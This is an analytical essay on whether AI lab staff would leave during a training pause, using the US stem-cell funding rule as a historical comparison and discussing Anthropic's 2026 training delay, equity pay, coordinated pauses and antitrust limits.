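Among scientists who ran their own laboratories, those working on stem cells were 1.6 times more likely than the others to have had a job offer in the past year and 5.3 times more likely to have had one from abroad, according to the excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). About 12% had both foreign and domestic offers. California voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in November 2004, and 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists came from the state, compared with 11% of the offers to the others.

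The offers show that employers wanted these researchers, as they would in any fashionable field. Levine warned that there were too few foreign offers to draw firm conclusions, and BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* adds that an offer doesn't necessarily lead to a move. The survey also covered only people working in the United States, so it missed anyone who had already left.

Levine asked the same people how likely they were to leave their institution within three or four years. The table compares the laboratory heads in his two groups.

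| Laboratory heads | Stem-cell scientists | Other biomedical scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely to leave | 34% | 21% |
| Have tenure | 48% | 72% |
| Aged 56 or over | 19% | 39% |
| Born in the US | 65% | 80% |

Age and tenure, rather than the rule, seem to explain the gap in the first row. As the next two rows show, the stem-cell scientists were younger and less likely to have tenure, and such people move more often in any field. When Levine adjusted for these differences, working on stem cells made no clear difference by itself.

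In states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, where the law appeared to forbid part of the work regardless of who funded it, stem-cell scientists rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the other factors in Levine's model would predict. Since the federal rule applied to everyone in the field, outright bans seem to have unsettled people more than the loss of federal money did, although the model explained only about 15% of the variation in their answers.

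Levine also listed eight factors that a state government might be able to affect and asked which would most influence a decision to move. Among laboratory heads, 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators and 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research. Junior scientists most often chose the availability of tenure. The laboratory heads' interest in collaborators resembles John Schulman's reason for joining Anthropic.

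Policy still affected where scientists wanted to go. In *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, Levine (2007) reports that states that supported the research made up 66% of the places stem-cell scientists named as their favorites, against 32% for the other group. He also asked scientists outside New Jersey to imagine that the state had approved a $380 million program, and their average interest in working there rose from 3.0 to 6.9 out of ten. However, respondents could express interest in the survey without committing to move.

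### Who actually moved

The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, in 2001 for Britain, where the law let scientists create embryos for research and even clone them. *Stem cell scientists may look overseas* (The Daily Northwestern, 2002) uses his move as its main example in warning of a "brain drain". But Pedersen had decided to leave before Bush announced the rule, and he blamed political uncertainty. His move is therefore evidence that scientists may leave because they fear a restriction, not that Bush's rule drove him out.

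He doesn't seem to have been typical. In *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, Verginer and Riccaboni (2021) tracked scientists from 1998 to 2008 through the addresses on their published papers. This is better evidence than a survey of intentions. Among human embryonic stem-cell scientists who changed city, the share going abroad rose in 2003 but soon fell back, and they found no conclusive evidence of an exodus. The share moving to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%. They call the overall effect of changes in the law on relocation "minor but noticeable".

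Some scientists stayed but did less of the restricted work. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The Scientist that he was limiting his "effort in this field" because the fundraising and the separate laboratory took so much time (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*). A tally of departures would count Gage as retained, even though the field had lost part of his work.

### How far US research fell behind

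To measure the effect on research, Furman and colleagues needed to estimate what US scientists would have produced without the rule. They started with 16 important human embryonic stem-cell papers that a government report had identified just before Bush's announcement. They then counted how many papers by US authors and how many by foreign authors cited these each year.

The US share of research was falling in many fields, so a fall in stem-cell research alone would be weak evidence that the rule had done harm. The study therefore made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also grew quickly after a US discovery in 1998, and the rule didn't apply to it. Laboratories rarely did both kinds of work, so stem-cell scientists were unlikely to have skewed the comparison by switching to RNA interference.

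To use invented numbers, suppose US and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year in each field before 2001. A few years later, foreign scientists publish 200 in each field, while US scientists publish 160 on RNA interference and 80 on stem cells. The US-to-foreign ratio is then 0.8 for RNA interference and 0.4 for stem cells. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5, so US stem-cell research is at half its expected level. Without the comparison field, the rule would appear to have cut the US ratio by 60%. The actual study used a statistical model that also allowed for the age of each paper and for some papers attracting more citations than others.

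On this measure, US output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–2003 and 29% below in 2004–2007. By 2007, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The rule can't explain most of the fall in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They point to the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election. In April 2001, the government had canceled its first meeting to review grant applications days before it was due. Like Pedersen, many scientists were probably reacting to what they thought might happen.

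Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that the rule had no significant effect on the total amount of US research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010. US scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

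The two studies' findings differ less than their summaries suggest. Vakili and colleagues found an early US lag, as Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) had in *An international gap in human ES cell research*. But only 42 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a total for the whole period mostly reflects later years, when US scientists were catching up. The total also overstates the US contribution, because a paper by a US and a British scientist counts in full for both countries. The rule probably did serious damage for about three years and little after that, except to the work it targeted, which was making new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite evidence that US scientists continued to lag in that small part of the field.

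### How scientists got around the rule

Rich universities recovered best. At the top 25 US research universities, output fell by about 33% on average, compared with 46% elsewhere, and almost fully recovered after 2003. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The money paid for research in buildings and laboratories kept separate from federally funded work. Less famous institutions relied more on federal money and had not fully recovered by 2007.

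Scientists also worked with colleagues abroad, which could give them access to a British or Israeli laboratory without having to take a job there. Papers with both US and foreign authors dropped in 2001, but the rule had no visible effect on them afterwards, while papers by US authors alone fell much further. Vakili and colleagues found that US stem-cell scientists had coauthors in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields in the study.

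State money probably helped to sustain the recovery in US research, but it came too late to have started it. The recovery began in 2004. New Jersey was the first state to award grants, in December 2005, and lawsuits held up California's until April 2006.

Other countries gained by investing in stem-cell research while the United States hesitated, even without many US scientists moving there. Researchers and officials in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that US reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field.

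The US rule was mild by international standards. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany and Japan, with much tighter limits, which often made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. Those countries produced 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic ones. Since they kept their share of papers in neighboring fields, most of their biologists probably worked on something else instead of emigrating.

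### How an AI pause would differ

Bush's rule limited who could pay for the work. Scientists who disliked it could find another funder and keep their jobs, colleagues and subject. A capabilities researcher at a paused AI lab couldn't escape the restriction by finding a donor, because the lab would have stopped the work. The bans in Germany and Japan are closer to a pause in this respect.

Leaving was also harder for the biologists. The rule covered the whole country, so they had to emigrate to escape it altogether, whereas many AI researchers could join a rival lab in the same city. The biologists also had less financial reason to leave. Those in Levine's survey worked at universities and nonprofit institutes, and the rule didn't threaten the value of years of pay held in shares. These differences suggest that the stem-cell case understates how many people a lab would lose if it paused alone.

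The scientists' opinion of the rule suggests the opposite. The government imposed it for moral reasons that most scientists rejected, and they worked hard to get around it. Staff who shared their employer's fear of what they were building would have less reason to get around its restrictions.

Biologists had once restricted their own research. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they better understood the dangers. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced this moratorium with safety rules in February 1975. The request came from leading scientists in the field and applied to every laboratory, so nobody could avoid it by changing employer. But the moratorium lasted only seven months and left most of biology untouched, so few careers probably depended on it.

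## Would the pattern survive a pause?

Anthropic would probably keep its success in attracting and retaining staff through a short delay, or a pause that its rivals joined, but would probably lose it in an indefinite unilateral pause, at least among capabilities researchers. No frontier lab has tried an indefinite unilateral pause, but Anthropic took a small step toward one in November 2026.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

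On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

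Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to indefinite work on alignment, security and monitoring. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These transfers are a rare direct test of whether capabilities researchers will tolerate a slowdown, but it is much too early to know the result. The useful comparison, a year from now, will be between the people Anthropic moved and similar people it did not move.

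The stock market reacted sooner. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened that morning, so in the stay condition this piece of restraint raised expected equity. The sums are large. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives the value of employees' shares as $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 people. If that total includes the seven founders, with about $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17 million, and 7% of that is $1.2 million. (The headcount is about twice the figure reported in August and close to LinkedIn's, so the August figure was probably out of date.)

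A 7% rise in one morning doesn't prove that investors like restraint. That is not a large move for this stock, which opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $88.30 the day after, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

The delay was also much milder than a pause, because Anthropic's research continued. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he used a model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since researchers who keep running experiments can use what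 they learn once training begins.

This makes the delay easy for capabilities researchers to accept, but it is also why the delay achieves so little. If Anthropic had stopped the experiments too, it would have slowed AI development more and given those researchers a much stronger reason to leave.

They may have lost even less than it seems. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover. If the weeks did fall in a natural gap between pretraining runs, a low departure rate this winter will be almost no evidence of how many people would leave during a real pause.

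### The staff who would have to stop

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a 2023 post, argues that labs fear losing their capabilities researchers if they pause, and that a unilateral pause could increase the number of companies building dangerous models. It imagines a lab that pauses once its models reach an agreed level of danger. People who leave at that point can help a less advanced lab reach the same level, and each additional lab at that level is another that might fail to stop. The author wants employees to stay put partly for that reason.

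Besides early warning, planned roles and paid leave, the post's remedies include a possible internal prediction market, in which employees would bet on whether a pause will happen. The leave could last for years, and managers would praise people for accepting small personal sacrifices when the company has to reorganize. As well as paying mainly in cash, a lab could buy back shares it had already given out, as one commenter suggested.

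Commenters disagreed most about whether a lab could quickly find other work for its researchers. One participant thought big companies rarely change what large groups do within days or weeks unless something like the start of COVID forces them to. Another replied that software companies reorganize all the time, and that good researchers probably already have safety projects in mind that they haven't prioritized. A third thought a lab that already spent a large share of its resources on safety could gradually absorb everyone else into that work, but a lab with a tiny safety team couldn't. Anthropic's transfers suggest that moving a hundred or more specialists is feasible, although that is still a small part of a company of 5,300.

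A rich lab could afford to put its researchers on paid leave. Paying 1,000 capabilities researchers $2.5 million each to do nothing would cost Anthropic $2.5 billion a year. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share-sale filing, the company had $131 billion on hand in October, before the offering. It had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, so in a long pause, paying for that would be a far bigger problem than paying researchers.

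But money does little for people who mainly want to do the work. Noam Shazeer turned down a chance to stay at Google on good terms because the company wouldn't promise to release his chatbot. Someone like him would probably find several years of paid leave worse than staying without that promise.

A commenter who wrote as a member of Anthropic's staff was more hopeful. This person agreed that a pause would be stressful, but expected the stress to come from whatever had caused the pause. If a lab's own model had just done something alarming, many of its capabilities researchers might want to stop. That depends on the lab showing them the evidence, which OpenAI's board failed to do when it fired Altman.

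### Illustration 3: the stay condition in a pause

Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year in cash and $1.5 million a year in shares, has a mission premium of $0.3 million, and could earn $2 million a year elsewhere. Staying is worth $2.8 million a year, so the researcher stays. The lab then pauses indefinitely and its shares lose 60% of their value. The year's shares are now worth $0.6 million, which reduces the value of staying to $1.9 million, so the researcher leaves for the $2 million job.

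In general, a person leaves when the fraction of share value lost is greater than

(cash + equity + mission premium − outside offer) / equity.

For this researcher that is 0.8 / 1.5, or 53%. A 50% fall would not have been enough.

The mission premium can also change when the lab pauses. In the table, three more researchers have the same pay and the same outside offer, in millions of dollars a year. All the numbers are invented.

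| Researcher | Premium before | Premium in the pause | Value of staying in the pause | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher above | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | Leaves |
| Safety researcher who has wanted a pause for years | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Stays |
| Capabilities researcher who wants to build the strongest model | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.4 | Leaves |
| Capabilities researcher frightened of the next model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 | Stays |

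Before the pause, all four would stay, and nobody could tell three of them apart by their pay or premium. So a high retention rate in good years is weak evidence of how a lab's staff would split in a pause.

Paying in cash would help the researcher in the first row. If the lab had paid $2 million in cash and $0.5 million in shares, staying would still be worth $2.5 million after the same 60% fall. With a small raise, cash pay would also be enough to keep the person in the third row, whose total would be $2 million, equal to the outside offer.

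But rivals would probably raise their offers. Microsoft and Salesforce were trying to hire OpenAI's staff within days of Altman's firing, and everyone in the industry would know that a paused lab's best people were unhappy. If the outside offer rose to $4 million, a researcher paid mostly in shares would need a mission premium above $2.4 million to stay, and all four researchers would leave, including the one who had wanted the pause.

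### Would Anthropic's staff revolt?

Some people who follow Anthropic expect its staff to react as OpenAI's did in 2023 if executives knowingly cut the value of the shares, for example by no longer scaling as fast as possible. They point out that Anthropic seems to pay about as much as OpenAI for people of similar skill, which suggests a small mission premium. They would put most of the staff in the first row of the illustration.

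The usual reply is that Anthropic's smaller hiring pool hides the discount. Skeptics answer that SpaceX also selects for belief in its mission, and that its employees accept worse conditions because of it. Neither side has measured the premium. Pay in normal times may also be a poor guide to what employees would do in a pause, since nobody at Anthropic has yet had to choose between the mission and most of their shares.

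Now that the shares have been sold to the public, the stay condition should count only the shares an employee has yet to earn, because employees keep the shares they have already earned whether they stay or go. Suppose the researcher in the first row also owns $10 million in earned shares. A pause that cuts their value by 60% costs the researcher $6 million. Quitting wouldn't recover any of that money, so the loss is a reason to oppose the pause from inside the lab rather than to leave.

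Employees who can sell their shares before a pause have less reason to oppose it. Anthropic's insiders can't all do that yet, because billions of their shares were still locked up after the offering. A long pause would hurt them most if it were announced before they could sell. If it were announced a year or two later, many of them would already have cash from selling shares. They could then afford to turn down a rival's offer, or to quit and start a company.

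Being a public company makes it harder for a lab to give advance notice of a pause. If its staff knew that a long pause was likely, the lab would have to tell investors or stop those employees from trading its shares, because US law forbids people to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. An internal prediction market on the chance of a pause would also create legal problems.

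Anthropic's staff could also have some formal power over a pause. The company has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and are supposed to look after the public interest. Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust. If the trustees wanted a pause, they would have to persuade people with a lot of money at stake. But overruling the trust would require the founders' votes, so a pause they supported would be much less likely to be overturned than Altman's dismissal was.

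### Short, indefinite and coordinated pauses

The length of a pause mainly affects the shares, and who else joins it mainly affects the outside offer. The next table gives the first researcher's figures for three kinds of pause, again in millions of dollars a year.

| Kind of pause | Year's shares | Value of staying | Outside offer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short and unilateral | 1.35 (down 10%) | 2.65 | 2.0 | Stays |
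| Indefinite and unilateral | 0.6 (down 60%) | 1.9 | 2.0 | Leaves |
| Indefinite and coordinated | 0.6 (down 60%) | 1.9 | 1.28 | Stays |

In the last row, the rival has paused too, so its shares also lose 60%. Its offer of $0.8 million in cash and $1.2 million in shares falls to $1.28 million.

A pause of a few weeks gives people little reason to leave. Someone who quit in the second week might barely have settled in at a rival before the old lab resumed training. A short pause also sets the lab back only a little, so its shares needn't fall much, and in Anthropic's case they rose.

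An indefinite unilateral pause could lead to repeated rounds of departures. Each departure makes it harder for the lab to catch up if it ever resumes, which lowers the share price again and drives out people who were barely willing to stay. A 60% fall is plausible. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A lab in this position might keep its safety researchers and still be unable to build a strong model again.

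Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, is only a partial counterexample, because its staff are still working toward a very powerful model.

A coordinated pause removes a researcher's nearest alternatives, but its effect depends on which labs it covers. A researcher could still join a startup, a foreign company or any developer that had refused to take part. Some would leave AI for finance or another well-paid field, which would hurt the lab they left but wouldn't speed up a competitor. One commenter on the 2023 post expected governments to go further, nationalizing the labs and forbidding researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else, which would leave researchers with almost no outside offers. But the commenter doubted that a government with that much control would want to pause, since it would see military uses for the technology.

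### Would rivals follow a lab that stopped alone?

All of this treats rivals' behavior as fixed. In 2026 some critics of Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause would change it. They suggested that the company stop capabilities work for about three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask the other labs to join. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said roughly that they would stop if the others did, and a pause would put them under great pressure to follow through. The critics thought slower labs such as Meta and xAI couldn't catch up in that time. They also noted that holding back one model, Mythos, got more attention from governments than years of warnings had.

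If they are right, the talent-flight argument also weakens, because a unilateral pause would soon become a coordinated one, leaving unhappy staff with few places to go.

Defenders of Anthropic's position replied that a lab can pause only once. If nobody follows, it has given up its lead and most of its influence. The critics had also pointed out that refusing the Pentagon seemed to help Anthropic's business, but it's much easier to see how that could happen than how a company could gain customers by no longer improving its product. Safety research also needs expensive computing power, and a lab without new models might soon be unable to pay for it.

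Others objected to the proposal's lack of evidence. They argued that a vague statement that current safety methods aren't good enough would leave people wondering about the lab's real motive, as they did when OpenAI's board said Altman had not been candid. They thought a lab should first try everything it can to fix the problem, then show its results to outside testers and competitors, and only then stop. That would also be the best way to keep its staff, who would have seen the failures themselves.

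A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put the main disagreement in numbers. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. The commenter didn't include the chance that others follow, but it is easy to add. Suppose the chance of a good outcome rises to 95% if everyone stops for long enough. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability that rivals follow is above

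(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 57%.

If rivals are nearly as careful as Anthropic, with a 75% chance of a good outcome, the threshold drops to 25%. So the answer depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is, which its employees have an obvious temptation to overestimate.

The same reasoning applies to who would leave. Jacob Coxon said that Anthropic's staff race because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Someone who holds that belief would see an indefinite unilateral pause as handing the future to worse people. Their mission premium would fall, even though they are safety-minded, and they might leave to start another lab that they trusted. Anthropic's founders did something similar in 2020.

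Lifland proposes a pause that could be temporary. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. He thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead. Staff would find it easier to wait out a pause that might end within months than an indefinite one, though they would have to believe in the plan for restarting.

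There is little evidence yet that one lab's restraint makes others stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every lab to pause its biggest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. OpenAI has recently moved closer to Anthropic, but it didn't wait for Anthropic's delay. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs individually adopt "common limits" on their models and not cross each one until they could monitor AI well enough. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published the company's own figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. But Kaplan also listed drawbacks to using pretraining loss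 as a limit, including that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns in later training.

### What Anthropic has promised

In its first responsible scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic once promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. During the pause, the company would work on the missing safeguards while customers kept the models they already had. This was close to what the incentives post called for on finances, but the policy included no plan for the staff.

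The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the binding promise to halt if the company couldn't make its models safe enough. Now, mainly while it is ahead, Anthropic should delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That duty ends once its lead is gone. A pause on these terms would end at about the point when an ambitious researcher had good reason to leave, because the lab wouldn't have to fall behind. The policy should therefore cause few researchers to leave, but only because it requires much less than an indefinite pause.

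In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to do so if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. They conceded that a unilateral pause is possible immediately, but said it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion they wanted.

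Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who called a pause "literally impossible" and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. In September, Musk and other industry leaders endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter on the November essay. Musk could endorse a slowdown without slowing down, so Giansiracusa may still be right about him.

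Amodei is less keen on pauses than his colleagues were in June. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He prefers a legal speed limit that would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much stronger model to make its future models more capable.

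Anthropic will try this itself, but for only 14 days, during which safety and security staff may still use the new model. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise alone. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it in place as AI research speeds up, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The longer legal wait, which he would like to extend further, would delay it by about two months.

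In the essay, Amodei also returns to the race to the top in hiring. He now says that rivals became interested in a responsible practice "almost without fail" once a few recruits had told those rivals that it drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some of these recruits named the practice because they wanted a job at a company that screens for cultural fit. If so, rivals would get a false idea of what recruits care about.

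Even if the recruits were sincere, a pause could weaken this influence. Amodei says it works best for the company in the lead, and a lab that paused alone would gradually lose that position. Safety-minded researchers might admire the lab more, but it might also be less able to make its rivals compete for them.

### What competition law allows

A lab can lawfully pause on its own, but agreeing with competitors to pause is riskier, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as automatically illegal, whatever the reason for them. A court might see a promise by several labs not to develop new products as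 very similar to an agreement to limit output.

Felstead compares versions of a scheme in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities and other labs then stop developing similar models. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself, and much larger if the labs sign a formal agreement. A middle option is for each lab to contract separately with the same outside auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output. The features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

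The labs can't count on safety as a legal defense, either. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of lawsuits and triple damages. A law requiring labs to stop at certain thresholds would largely solve the problem, because labs could obey it without making an agreement with each other.

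Pachocki's wording is on the safer side of this line because each lab would adopt the limits individually. It would be less safe if the labs negotiated the limits together and each adopted them only because the others had promised to.

A lab that feared losing people might want its rivals to promise not to hire them during the pause, but this would also be legally risky. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over agreements not to approach each other's staff. They settled, and four of them later paid $415 million to end a lawsuit by their workers. Since 2016 the department has warned that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes if they aren't needed for a legitimate joint project. Courts are more lenient when they are needed, but labs could use that defense only if the pause itself was lawful.

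The rule is justified because a no-hire agreement removes the outside offer from the stay condition, leaving researchers to accept whatever the lab pays. Each rival could legally decide on its own not to recruit from a paused lab. But every rival would have a strong incentive to recruit anyway, since the first to do so could have its pick of the staff.

### When AI does more of the research

Researchers' departures matter less if labs need fewer people. Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems as of May 2026. In a standard test of making AI training code run faster, Anthropic's best model achieved a 52-fold speedup in April, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. In another experiment, AI agents worked on the open safety problem of how to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. Two researchers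 had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of computing power, though their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

People still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Favaro and Clark think humans are still better than AI at this sort of judgment and at knowing which results to trust, although AI is improving at these too.

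While people still direct the work of AI agents, losing an ordinary engineer should matter less to a lab, and losing a leading researcher may matter more. If one person with good judgment can direct work that used to need a whole team, a rival that hires that person gains most of the team's abilities. The rival also has agents that can test the newcomer's ideas immediately. The talent-flight argument would then apply to perhaps a few dozen people at each lab, and a lab that wanted to pause could concentrate on persuading them.

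If AI learns to choose the problems as well, progress will depend mainly on computing power. A commenter on the 2023 post predicted that careless labs could then carry on even if every conscientious researcher refused to work for them. A paused lab wouldn't have to worry about losing staff to its rivals, but it also couldn't slow them down by attracting the field's most careful researchers.

Under Amodei's waiting period, a lab that finished a much stronger model would have to rely on weaker AI and its own researchers to improve its next one for 60 to 90 days. This would slow the automation of research, so researchers would remain worth poaching for longer.
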